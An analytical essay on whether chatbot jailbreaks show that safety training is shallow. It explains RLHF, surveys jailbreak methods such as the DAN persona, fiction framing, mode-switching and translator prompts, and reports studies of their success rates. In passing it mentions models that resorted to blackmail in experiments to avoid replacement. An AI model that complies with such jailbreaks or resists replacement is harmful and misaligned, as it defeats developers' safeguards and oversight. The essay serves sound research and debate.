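# Chatbot jailbreaks as evidence that safety training was superficial

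## How chatbots are trained to refuse, and what a jailbreak is

Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT to refuse some requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to do something it was trained to refuse, and users found the first ones for ChatGPT within a day of its release in November 2022. Some writers took how easily this was done as evidence that safety training produces only shallow compliance, and as a reason to fear more capable systems built the same way. Others replied that a jailbreak is a person misusing a tool and reveals little about what a future AI system would pursue if left to itself. The dispute depends partly on what safety training does, which is simpler than the name suggests, and partly on the word "superficial", which people use for at least three different claims.

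### From predicting text to pleasing a judge

Every chatbot of this kind begins as a base model, a neural network that has learned only to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the predictions are good. This doesn't make the model useful to talk to. The philosopher Raphaël Millière points out in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) that the original GPT-3, when asked a factual question, often repeated the question or produced variations on it. A base model also has no particular tendency to refuse. If it is given the title of a manual for making something dangerous, it will probably continue writing the manual, and will do so accurately if the training text contained the information.

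The classic description of the remaining steps is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a set of models that were the forerunners of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts. It then fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts, which means it trained the model further to imitate the contractors' answers.

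Next came preference training. For each of some 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine answers, which yields anything from 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. On these comparisons the team trained a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. A simple rule, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) traces to work by Bradley and Terry in 1952, connects the numbers to the rankings:

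P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

If the two answers have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a person prefers a is one half. If a's reward is higher by 2, the chance is 1/(1 + e^−2), or about 0.88. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the contractor's actual choice. With a gap of 2, the penalty is about 0.13 if the contractor preferred a and about 2.13 if the contractor preferred b, so confident mistakes change the parameters most.

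The predictions depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding ten to every reward wouldn't change them. Rewards are therefore used to guess which of two answers a contractor would pick, not to measure how good or harmful an answer is. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

In the last step the chatbot-to-be writes answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is the "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) of the literature. Stripped of one optional term, the quantity it tries to make as large as possible is:

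average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The second part is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is computed by taking answers the trained model writes, subtracting each answer's log probability under the starting model from its log probability under the trained model, and averaging the results. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the trained model favours answers that were improbable under the starting model. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02, and their starting model was the fine-tuned one, not the base model.

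### Where the refusals come from

InstructGPT is an example of the method, which its makers adapted from earlier research on summarising text, but it doesn't account for chatbots' refusals. During training, Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user above harmlessness, and the finished models mostly followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When prompted to be as biased as possible, they produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. The team left refusals to later work and worried that a model might over-generalise and refuse innocent requests.

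Developers have since used the same training methods, with different data, to teach chatbots to refuse. One way is to include refusals among the example answers. *RISA* (2026), which reviews such methods, reports that a small number of safety examples can improve a model's behaviour, but too many cause the over-refusal that the InstructGPT team had feared. Another way is to use preference pairs. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. For safety, the developers marked a refusal as the better answer. They compared refusals written by people with refusals that the model produced under a special instruction, and chose the model's. Their full set of more than 100,000 pairs also covered writing and instruction-following.

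A pair like this marks refusing as better than complying for one particular prompt. If there is a principle behind that choice, the network has to learn it from many examples, and the training score alone cannot show whether it has.

### What the objective leaves open

The formula averages only over the training prompts. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) makes this explicit by writing the prompt x as a draw from a dataset D. A prompt that resembles nothing in D doesn't affect the score, whatever the model would answer. The model's behavior on such a prompt depends on how far its training generalizes.

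What a model learns in training sometimes carries over to prompts very different from its training examples. More than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, yet the model could often follow instructions in other languages, and it answered questions about computer code more reliably than GPT-3 did. So a model won't necessarily fail on a prompt it wasn't trained on, though the training objective doesn't guarantee that it will succeed.

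The penalty keeps the model close to what it was before. Developers include it because without it a model can drift into "reward hacking", giving bad answers that still score well with the reward model. But the penalty also preserves habits that nobody wanted. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a result by Korbak and colleagues showing that training with the penalty, if carried through to the end, amounts to a Bayesian update. The starting model supplies the prior probabilities, and β controls how strongly the reward revises them. Each answer's final probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(r/β).

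Suppose the starting model refuses a harmful request 10% of the time and complies otherwise, and that refusing earns 2 more units of reward than complying. With β at 1, training raises the refusal rate to about 45%. With β at 0.5, the model refuses about 86% of the time. With β at 0.1, it complies roughly once in 54 million tries, and no positive β brings the probability of complying to zero.

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) emphasized that last fact. They argued that the penalty leaves the model able to produce harmful answers however long training continues, and proved that, given their assumptions, an attacker can probably find a prompt that elicits them. The proof assumes the attacker can shift the model's output far enough by rewording the request, which is much of what needs explaining. The arithmetic above also suggests caution about blaming the penalty. At β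 = 0.02, a fully trained model would give the harmful answer to that prompt so rarely that nobody would ever see it, although real training stops short of this ideal.

Experiments also suggest that the penalty plays a modest role. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that any penalty above zero forces a trade-off between average reward and the rarity of bad outputs. But the experimenters had to raise the penalty's weight to 10 to see a difference; at 0.1 or 1, the results were essentially the same as with no penalty. Su and colleagues changed the penalty so that it pulls the model towards what the starting model would have written if the harmful prompt had come with a reminder to behave ethically. Across eleven kinds of attack on a standard set of forbidden requests, the average success rate fell from 42% to 37%. Most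 of the problem remained, which suggests that the limited range of training prompts accounts for more of it than the penalty does.

### One forbidden request, seen from three sides

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get into a former partner's email account, and the chatbot refuses. The person then makes the same request as part of a story, and the chatbot explains how to do it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, defines misuse as a user deliberately having an AI system do harm against the developer's wishes. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot to get help with something they know is harmful fits this definition. The paper lists resistance to jailbreaks among the defences against misuse.

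The word "jailbreak" refers only to the failure of the developer's safeguard, whatever the user's intent. A tester on the developer's own staff who typed the same story would also have jailbroken the model, without misusing it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) distinguishes jailbreaking from direct prompt injection, in which a user gets a system to do something its safety rules allow but its higher-priority instructions do not. Many writers, including Millière, use the terms more loosely.

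Su and colleagues give a stricter definition, which shows that jailbreaking is a matter of degree. They split a prompt into the content it seeks and the wording around that content, and let the attacker change only the wording. A prompt counts as a jailbreak if the chance of a harmful answer reaches some threshold. If the threshold is 1%, a prompt that just meets it needs about a hundred tries, on average, to get one harmful answer. A model can therefore look safe when asked once but still give a harmful answer to someone who keeps trying.

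Misalignment, in the sense that matters for the argument about future AI, means that a system pursues goals its developer did not intend, without a user steering it toward them. The email case gives no sign of this, because the user supplied the goal. The same chatbot would show misalignment if it was asked only to sort an inbox and began forwarding the messages to an outside address, in pursuit of a goal nobody had given it.

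The boundary is less clear than the example suggests. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as a system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent, but they read "knowingly" so broadly that it includes a learned, "instinctive" bias. They also say that their categories overlap. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) say that, as a first approximation, an AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its "designers/users" want. But in a jailbreak the designers want a refusal and the user wants an answer, so whether the chatbot is doing well depends on whose wishes are used to judge it. A good part of the disagreement over what jailbreaks show comes from choosing one of these standards without saying so.

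### Three meanings of "superficial"

People who call safety training superficial may mean that refusals are brittle, working on prompts like those in training but failing on unfamiliar ones. This is a claim about behaviour, so one can test it by trying prompts. Millière holds a version of it. In his example, a model trained to refuse a simple question about building a bomb will usually refuse a similar one about a missile, but it will not be prepared for a new kind of attack.

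They may instead mean that training changed little inside the network, so the base model's abilities remain but are harder to reach. Millière also believes this, and rightly treats it as a separate claim. Researchers can test it by examining the network's parameters and internal activity, or by measuring how much further training it takes to undo the refusals.

Or they may mean that the model is indifferent, that it declines without caring about the harm. This is the claim that frightens people, and it is the hardest to test. It may not even make sense for present systems. In an earlier paper, *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023), Millière defined alignment purely by behaviour to avoid having to say what it would take for a model to have moral values.

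*Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (2025) suggests that successful jailbreaks could mean that a model's safety goal is "brittle, incomplete, or easily overridden" by other goals, such as following instructions, and that its alignment might be superficial. That may be so, but a model that has a safety goal is not indifferent to safety, even if other goals override it, although the two cases are easy to confuse.

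People are the clearest evidence that someone can care about a rule and still be tricked into breaking it. An employee who cares about security may still give a password to a caller who sounds senior and desperate. Fraudsters rely on this, and Millière compares it to jailbreaks, although he thinks people resist such tricks far better because they can stop and deliberate. Conversely, a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens a chatbot's inputs or outputs and blocks forbidden ones, might stop nearly every attack, but nobody would say it cared about the victims.

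The size of the change inside a network also does not determine how well refusals hold up. A small adjustment could be enough if it tied refusing to a broad concept of harm that the base model had already learned, while extensive retraining on a narrow set of prompts could produce refusals that cover only similar prompts. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three models and found that the method changes how a network computes a refusal. Training on written reasons for each safety decision produced a distinct kind of computation in all three models. No method met all three of the researchers' goals, which were refusals that do not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct.

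## How users got round ChatGPT's and GPT-4's refusals, 2022 to 2023

Role-play jailbreaks, which ask a model to answer as a character to whom its rules supposedly don't apply, are older than ChatGPT. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) described them that September in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They paid 324 crowd workers in the United States to red-team chatbots at the AI company Anthropic, which meant looking for faults by trying to get the chatbots to say harmful things. The workers made 38,961 attempts and counted about 35% of them as successes.

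None of the nearly 39,000 paid attempts that Anthropic released used the role-play method, which ChatGPT's users would find within a day. The company's own staff found it while testing informally. When they asked a model trained with RLHF to play a malevolent character, it produced offensive text.

The paper also reported that, according to an automatic scorer, models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, while the other models did not. But the workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size, and people who reviewed a sample of the conversations often disagreed about which attacks had worked.

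### The first week of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By the end of the day users had found several ways past its refusals, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* (2022). Some users assigned the chatbot a character, often a villain. Others asked for fiction in which somebody explains the forbidden thing. Others told the chatbot that it was in a test mode or was helping to improve its own filter, to make a harmful answer seem useful. Users also asked for answers in an odd form, such as a poem or a cutesy internet dialect. This is a mild kind of encoding, because the content stays the same but the text no longer looks like a typical harmful answer.

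Some attempts failed. ChatGPT refused a user who asked for help with the accuracy of a novel, and Mowshowitz saw signs that OpenAI was already adding safeguards.

On 4 December the programmer Simon Willison (2022), in *A new AI game*, described getting round refusals as a game. The player asks the chatbot for ideas for crimes, gets a refusal, and then tries to persuade the chatbot to give them anyway. Starting with a refusal made the game much harder, because the model takes the earlier conversation into account. For the same reason, once the chatbot had begun to cooperate, Willison could push it to make worse suggestions. People were already calling this "jailbreaking", and Willison doubted that anyone could fix it.

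The closest thing to a controlled test that week was a blog post of 5 December, *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* (2022). The blogger tried many of the published methods, mostly with the same request for instructions on starting a car without its key. A short instruction to switch modes, which had worked the day before, now failed, but a longer prompt based on the same idea still worked. Poems, code and dialogue worked inconsistently. An instruction to ignore the content filter worked only after repeated reminders, to which the blogger attributed the success.

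One person tried each method a few times, and a chatbot's answers vary between attempts, so a method that failed on 5 December may have failed by chance rather than because OpenAI had patched it. Still, the result for the mode-switching prompts suggests that OpenAI had blocked a particular wording but not the method itself.

### Successive versions of one persona

The best-known jailbreak of the winter of 2022 to 2023 was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". Users told ChatGPT to play DAN, a character free of OpenAI's rules. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* dates the first version to 15 December 2022 and the second, which fixed some problems, to the next day. Users revised the prompt after noticing that certain words made the chatbot drop the character. Version 3.0 appeared on 9 January 2023, at about the time OpenAI cracked down.

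Version 5.0, posted on 4 February, added a threat. The persona had a stock of points, lost some each time it refused, and would "die" when they ran out. Its inventor thought this scared the chatbot into submission, though a model trained to continue text can write a character who gives in to threats without feeling fear itself. Two more versions followed on 7 February, Vice reported, and by then OpenAI appeared to have added more filters.

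DAN was less reliable than its fame suggests. Vice's reporters got ChatGPT to adopt the persona, but it refused two of their requests while still in character. In *See How Reddit Users Have Unlocked the Dark Side of ChatGPT*, Dirks (2023) reported that CNBC had got a violent haiku and some other forbidden answers out of it, but that the method worked only sporadically. Most people knew DAN from screenshots, and users had little reason to share screenshots of refusals.

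### What OpenAI claimed for GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes what the company added to ordinary RLHF to improve the model's refusals. A classifier, itself a version of GPT-4, graded answers against a written rubric and rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. To help the model tell the two apart, OpenAI had its models rewrite forbidden requests into harmless ones that were as similar as possible. The company also recruited more than 50 experts to attack the model, and trained on data from workers who had tried to get round its refusals.

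OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to respond to requests for forbidden content. This is a relative reduction, so if GPT-3.5 had answered 50 out of 1,000 such requests, GPT-4 would have answered 9. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 followed company policy 29% more often on sensitive requests, such as medical questions. On a standard set of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, GPT-4 produced it 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

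OpenAI wrote that training on the workers' attempts had made the model more robust to jailbreaks but hadn't solved the problem, and it showed a jailbreak that still worked on the released model. That jailbreak used the system message, the text a developer writes to set up a chatbot's behaviour. In the system card, the part of the report that covers risks, OpenAI added that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour while the base model's capabilities, including its potential to generate harmful content, "remain latent". It recommended monitoring users and adding other layers of defence.

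### How soon outsiders broke it

VentureBeat's *Hacker demonstrates security flaws in GPT-4 just one day after launch* reported that Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, had broken the model's safeguards. Albert told VentureBeat that jailbreaking was fun and an interesting way to test the models. Vice described a wider community of users who stress-tested each new GPT model and saw themselves as resisting OpenAI's growing secrecy.

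Albert also ran Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors posted jailbreaks and voted on how well they worked. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) described two of them in April. One cast the chatbot as an evil confidant. It got lock-picking instructions out of the original ChatGPT but worked only occasionally on GPT-4. The other cast the model as a translator and, according to Albert, could get GPT-4 to explain in detail how to make a petrol bomb. OpenAI told Metz that it learned from people who pushed its models to their limits, but that it might suspend or ban users who persistently broke its rules. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the company was considering paying people who found weaknesses.

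*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (May 2023) compared the two models on the same jailbreaks. GPT-4 stopped 15.5% of the attempts on average. It did better on requests for harmful content, such as hateful or violent text, where the success rate fell by 38.4%, but 45.2% of attempts still succeeded. GPT-4 seems to have improved much more on plain requests than on disguised ones, though the comparison is rough because OpenAI's 82% figure comes from different questions.

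### A year of jailbreaks, collected and tested

Press reports and screenshots show that jailbreaks were possible. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied how common and effective they were in *Do Anything Now*, using 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources, including Reddit forums, Discord servers and websites for trading prompts. The team classed 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, mostly based on users' tags. Three people then checked a sample of 400 prompts, half of them jailbreaks, and agreed almost perfectly on which were which.

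Amateurs did most of this. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The team sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families by similarity of wording. Most families were small and lasted 42 days on average. The eleven largest lasted an average of 208 days, and the longest-lived, which described the chatbot as being in a special developer mode, lasted 280 days. Most jailbreaks resembled ordinary prompts that ask ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story, which makes them hard to filter by meaning.

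For the main test, the researchers took five jailbreaks from each of the eleven largest families. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions on each of 13 subjects restricted by OpenAI's usage policy, and combined every jailbreak with every question five times. That made 107,250 trials per model (5 × 11 × 30 × 13 × 5), too many to read, so they used another language model, ChatGLM, to judge whether each response answered the question. ChatGLM was right on about 90% of 400 examples that the researchers labelled by hand.

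The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered, first when asked plainly and then under the average jailbreak. The second figure is the attack success rate. Both models are the March 2023 versions.

| Subject | ChatGPT, plain | ChatGPT, jailbreak | GPT-4, plain | GPT-4, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 5.3 | 51.7 | 1.3 | 54.4 |
| Malware | 8.7 | 64.0 | 7.3 | 56.8 |
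| Physical harm | 11.3 | 60.3 | 12.0 | 46.9 |
| Legal opinion | 78.0 | 77.9 | 80.0 | 83.6 |
| Political lobbying | 96.7 | 89.6 | 97.3 | 91.0 |
| Average of all 13 subjects | 41.0 | 68.5 | 44.2 | 68.5 |

The averages are misleading because the usage policy restricted some kinds of request that the models hardly ever refused. ChatGPT answered nearly all the questions about political lobbying when asked plainly, and jailbreaks made it slightly less likely to answer because some personas led it to stay in character and decline. The rows for illegal activity, malware and physical harm are more informative. On illegal activity, GPT-4 refused plain requests more reliably than ChatGPT but was no better at resisting jailbreaks.

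The average success rate of jailbreaks understates the danger because an attacker can choose the best one. The most effective prompt for ChatGPT got answers to 99.8% of the forbidden questions, and the most effective one for GPT-4 got answers to 99.9%. These were universal jailbreaks, meaning that each worked on most forbidden requests. Five prompts got answers to more than 95% of the questions on both models, and the earliest of them had been online for more than 240 days.

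That figure measures how long people could find the prompt, not how long it worked. It may also be too low, because the earliest DAN-type prompt in the collection dates from 8 January 2023, more than three weeks after the first version recorded by Know Your Meme.

Shen and colleagues ran the same 55 prompts on later versions of ChatGPT to see how long jailbreaks kept working. The average success rate barely changed between the March version (68.5%) and the June version (67.1%), but fell to 10.3% on the version of 6 November. On that version, 39 of the 55 prompts worked less than 10% of the time, and the most successful prompt worked 47.7% of the time.

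The share of plain questions that ChatGPT answered hardly changed, from 41.0% in March to 41.6% in November. When the researchers combined the failed jailbreaks with a harmless question, such as a simple sum, the November version refused that too. They suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts. That explanation fits the evidence better than a general improvement in the model's judgement, which would have let it answer the sum.

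The safeguard was easy to get round. Small changes to the wording of the most effective jailbreaks raised the best success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. Of 129 prompts sampled from smaller, less popular families of jailbreaks, three still worked more than 80% of the time on the November version without rewording.

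## The case that jailbreaks exposed a thin layer of training

Mowshowitz took jailbreaks as a warning about AI within days of ChatGPT's release. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* is mostly screenshots, which Mowshowitz published to show the "full futility of this type of approach". Mowshowitz argued that if a system has an ability, somebody will find a way to use it, and that "no amount of output tuning will take that capability away".

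### Patches over an ability

It is hard to dispute that the ability survives safety training. OpenAI acknowledged this in GPT-4's system card a few months later. Deleting an ability has also proved difficult. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) examined "unlearning" methods, which aim to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of teaching the model to withhold it, and recovered most of the knowledge these methods had supposedly removed.

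The more people look for a way to the ability, the more likely it is that one of them will find it. Suppose a random attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of getting past the refusals. A tester who makes a thousand attempts will almost certainly find nothing. If a million users make one attempt each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, and that user can post the prompt for everyone else. Real users do much better because they learn from each other's attempts.

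So there is good reason not to rely on refusals to keep a dangerous ability from the public. But the fact that a model still has the ability after safety training is weak evidence about its values. A locksmith's ability to open other people's front doors doesn't show that the locksmith's honesty is superficial.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, suggested in December 2022 why training might leave abilities in place. To predict a large part of the internet, a network has to learn complicated, general patterns that it reuses for many purposes. Knowing how a car's ignition works, for example, helps it predict repair manuals, crime novels and insurance reports. If developers then train the model not to explain how to steal cars, training could remove that knowledge, which would make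 the model worse at those other tasks, or it could add a small check that recognises the forbidden request. The check is much simpler, so a training process that adjusts the parameters in small steps will probably find it first.

Yudkowsky offered this as a hypothesis and thought nobody could see inside a network well enough to confirm it. The penalty in RLHF for moving away from the starting model also favors superficial changes, since a change confined to forbidden requests incurs a smaller penalty than one that alters the model's answers everywhere.

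Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't explain why the check missed so much. A person who learns not to discuss a subject presumably also keeps the knowledge and adds a habit of noticing when the subject comes up, which works tolerably well. ChatGPT's check caught the plain question about stealing a car but often missed the same question when the user asked for the answer as a poem. One possible reason is a shortage of examples. GPT-3 learned to predict text from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the preference training that made InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts. If so, more varied examples should make the check cover more. Yudkowsky expected worse. He thought it was harder to train an ability out of a network than to train it in, and he saw ChatGPT's failures as an early item in a predictable series of unpleasant surprises.

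### Trying hard and failing

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, focused less on the mechanism than on the fact that OpenAI, one of the world's leading AI companies, had failed. The company badly wanted a chatbot that journalists couldn't trick into saying something racist and worked hard to make one, but users got around its restrictions almost at once. Alexander had also asked people in the field whether they had a better method ready for more powerful systems, and they admitted that they did not.

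Alexander expected OpenAI to fix most of the embarrassing failures. In a few months or years, chatbots might be about as secure as other software, which intelligence agencies and a few obsessives can break but most people use as intended. That would be good enough for a chatbot, but not for a system whose first failure was a disaster, or for one clever enough to behave well in training and pursue its own goals afterwards.

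Many people hoped that a more intelligent system would know what its makers wanted and act accordingly. Alexander thought ChatGPT's behaviour counted against this idea. When a user asked it to play Yudkowsky, it explained why its behaviour was wrong and then carried on with it. Alexander wasn't sure how much to make of this, since people can also explain why something is bad for them and do it anyway.

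The claim that OpenAI had tried as hard as it could is open to question. It evidently released ChatGPT knowing of some failures, since it said at the time that the chatbot would sometimes respond to harmful instructions. Yudkowsky suspected that the scale of the jailbreaking had still surprised the company, while other researchers thought that OpenAI had expected roughly this and found it acceptable. GPT-4 better supports Alexander's argument, because OpenAI had by then seen months of jailbreaks and trained against them, and users still jailbroke the model within a day.

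### A story-writer that must never hurt anyone

Alexander's evidence that more effort brings diminishing returns came from an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Alexander's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, which appeared shortly before ChatGPT's jailbreaks made the subject famous, describes two ways training can fail. An AI that has learned not to commit murder might sell food containing arsenic because it doesn't know that arsenic kills. Or it might know what kills people but have learned only not to murder adults, because none of its training examples involved children. Alexander expected ignorance to disappear as AI systems became more capable, but saw a danger that they would keep following the wrong rule.

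Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, chose a task that let them look for both kinds of failure. Their system read three sentences of fan fiction and had to add a fourth in which no character suffered a new injury. The team wanted a system that, as far as they could tell, never failed. One language model proposed sentences, and a much smaller one, the classifier, estimated the probability that each sentence contained an injury. The team discarded any sentence that scored above about 0.2%. This strict limit also discarded about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but the first model could always propose another, and human judges found the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones.

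The team first trained the classifier on 166,210 passages that contractors had labelled. It then attacked the classifier in three rounds, training it on the failures after each one. In the first round, contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier would miss. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' examples. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements. People wrote about 8,200 of these examples, and GPT-3 produced more than 14,000.

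The team trained the classifier on about 6,400 of the human examples and 12,500 of the paraphrases, and kept the rest for checking. The table compares the classifier before and after the attacks.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes for a contractor to find a failure, without the tool | 20 | 44 |
| Minutes for a contractor to find a failure, with the tool | 13 | 26 |
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in ordinary passages | 2 | 2 |
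| Harmless sentences rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Attackers needed about twice as long but still succeeded. In ordinary passages, the classifier missed about one injury in 1,200 both before and after, although with so few misses the test could hardly have detected an improvement.

Redwood trained a filter and halved the rate at which paid attackers found failures. Alexander later described this inaccurately, writing that Redwood had used RLHF, as OpenAI did, and had needed 6,000 bad responses to halve its failure rate. The experiment did not test his guess that another 6,000 examples might halve the rate again without ever bringing it to zero.

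In September 2022, Redwood Research acknowledged in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the project had fallen "well short" of its target and that its first announcement had been too positive. In about 40 minutes, one of the researchers got the final classifier to pass a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%.

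The team also suspected that much of the apparent progress came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the contractors' attacks, without becoming more reliable on anything else. If so, this is the project's best evidence for the thin-layer view, because a narrow patch would have the same effect.

But the team blamed much of the failure on the classifier's limited understanding. It was too small to learn much from the attacks, and it often didn't realise that a passage implied an injury. In one of Alexander's examples, a character must press a button before a timer runs out or a crate will crush her legs, and the timer runs out. A model can miss that implication without misunderstanding the rule. Redwood Research concluded that nobody should expect to get this kind of reliability easily while making many mistakes, but that the project gave little evidence about what a better-run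 attempt could do.

It even gave a reason for optimism. The catastrophes it treated as most worrying, such as an AI hacking its own data centre and feeding the operators false information, take great skill. An AI can't cause them out of ignorance, so training one to avoid them should be comparatively easy.

### The same premise without a takeover

About two months after ChatGPT's release, the psychologist Gary Marcus called its guardrails "lipstick on an amoral pig" in *Inside the Heart of ChatGPT's Darkness*. He argued that the chatbot never reasons about right and wrong. In his account, whether it refuses depends on how closely the wording of a request resembles its training data, so a user can change the answer by rewording the request. He predicted that OpenAI would fix the failures people publicised but that people would find others, because the fixes were superficial too.

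Marcus's claim is too strong if taken literally. InstructGPT could often follow instructions in languages that made up a tiny part of its training, which it couldn't have done by matching words. But something like what he described does happen. For example, the November 2023 version of ChatGPT refused to do even a simple sum when the request came inside a jailbreak.

Marcus is a sceptic about current AI and thought ChatGPT might come to look like a publicity stunt. In his essay, he shares Alexander's premise that training had produced good manners without good values, and he is just as pessimistic about aligning such systems with a finite amount of data. But the disaster he predicts is the spread of propaganda through troll farms and networks of fake websites. If the chatbot is not a moral agent, it has no malice of its own, and the danger comes from its users. One can therefore believe that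 safety training is superficial in every sense and still see no reason to expect an AI takeover.

### The easiest rule to teach

The fullest recent version of the argument is a 2026 post, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*. Inner misalignment means that a model behaves as intended in training but has learned a different objective, which becomes apparent when conditions change. The post argues against the view that alignment will be fairly easy because human values are all over the training data and a capable learner will pick them up. It treats jailbreaks as a test of that view.

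The test uses only flagrant requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe or for help in attacking a hospital's computers. The rule against helping with these is simple. It appears throughout the training data, developers reinforce it heavily, and no one paid to rate answers would have marked a nerve agent recipe as a good one. AI companies also have strong commercial and legal reasons to get it right. If alignment were easy in any case, it should be easy in this one. Yet for years users have got round the rule by changing a request's language, tense or file format, none of which would make a person think the request was harmless. The author concludes that models have learned narrow substitutes for the rule that work on familiar prompts.

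This is a better argument than pointing at ChatGPT's first week, because the post specifies in advance what the optimists should have expected. It also differs from Marcus's argument. He thinks the chatbot fails because it understands nothing about harm, so a system with real understanding might do better. According to the post, the model already knows that the answer is harmful and gives it anyway.

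Much of the argument depends on the claim that models seem to know the rules they break. The author uses this claim to answer the objection that jailbreaks show only a lack of robustness to hostile inputs. But a model that can recognise a harmful request when asked directly may not apply that knowledge while working on a translation or a piece of code. Some jailbreaks also tell the model a false story in which helping would be the right thing to do. As one reader of the post objected, an agent that has been fooled need not be misaligned. Another reader argued that asking whether a model is aligned makes no sense without saying which of its personas one means.

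The rule may also be harder to teach than to state. Developers want a chatbot to refuse a poisoner but help a chemistry student, a crime novelist or a security guard, who may ask for much the same facts. Training in refusal therefore has to allow for legitimate requests, and a jailbreak can exploit that allowance even when the underlying request is plainly harmful.

The post concedes that even if developers solved jailbreaks, this would be only weak evidence that alignment is easy, because it would have taken them years of trial and error. That is fair, but it also limits the argument. Persistent jailbreaks count against the idea that models acquire good values without effort, but they leave open whether developers can instil those values with enough work.

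MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* (2026) uses jailbreaks as a smaller part of a broader case. It argues that a chatbot's friendly persona is no sign of "underlying friendliness", and its first evidence is that a few words can jailbreak any AI to date, often within hours of release. It then cites failures that involved no jailbreak, including chatbots that encouraged users' delusions and models that resorted to blackmail in experiments to avoid being replaced. Those cases bear more directly on what an AI would do unprompted, so someone who thought jailbreaks proved nothing could still accept much of the memo.

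### From bypassed refusals to the wrong values

Put together, the arguments run as follows:

1. Users keep getting chatbots to do what developers trained them to refuse, often soon after release.
2. The developers have tried hard to prevent this, and the rule they are trying to teach is simple.
3. So the training has tied refusals to familiar kinds of prompt without teaching the model the rule behind them.
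4. A model that hasn't learned the rule doesn't hold the value that the rule expresses.
5. What is true of refusals is true of anything else that developers try to instil in the same way, including the goals a system pursues when nobody is steering it.
6. Developers will build much stronger systems by much the same methods, and greater ability will not correct the fault.
7. Therefore, stronger systems will not hold our values.

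Mowshowitz's original point needs little more than the first premise. Yudkowsky's account of patches explains the third. Marcus accepts the first four premises and shares the doubts about alignment in the fifth, but he fears what people will do with the systems. Alexander and MIRI accept the whole argument.

The first premise was plainly true in 2023. Whether it is still true depends on how much harder refusals have become to break since then. That also affects the sixth premise, because steady improvement would suggest that better models or methods can correct the fault.

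The third premise is an inference from the failures to their cause. Other explanations of why refusals fail on unfamiliar prompts would weaken it, as would evidence that refusal training reaches deep into the network.

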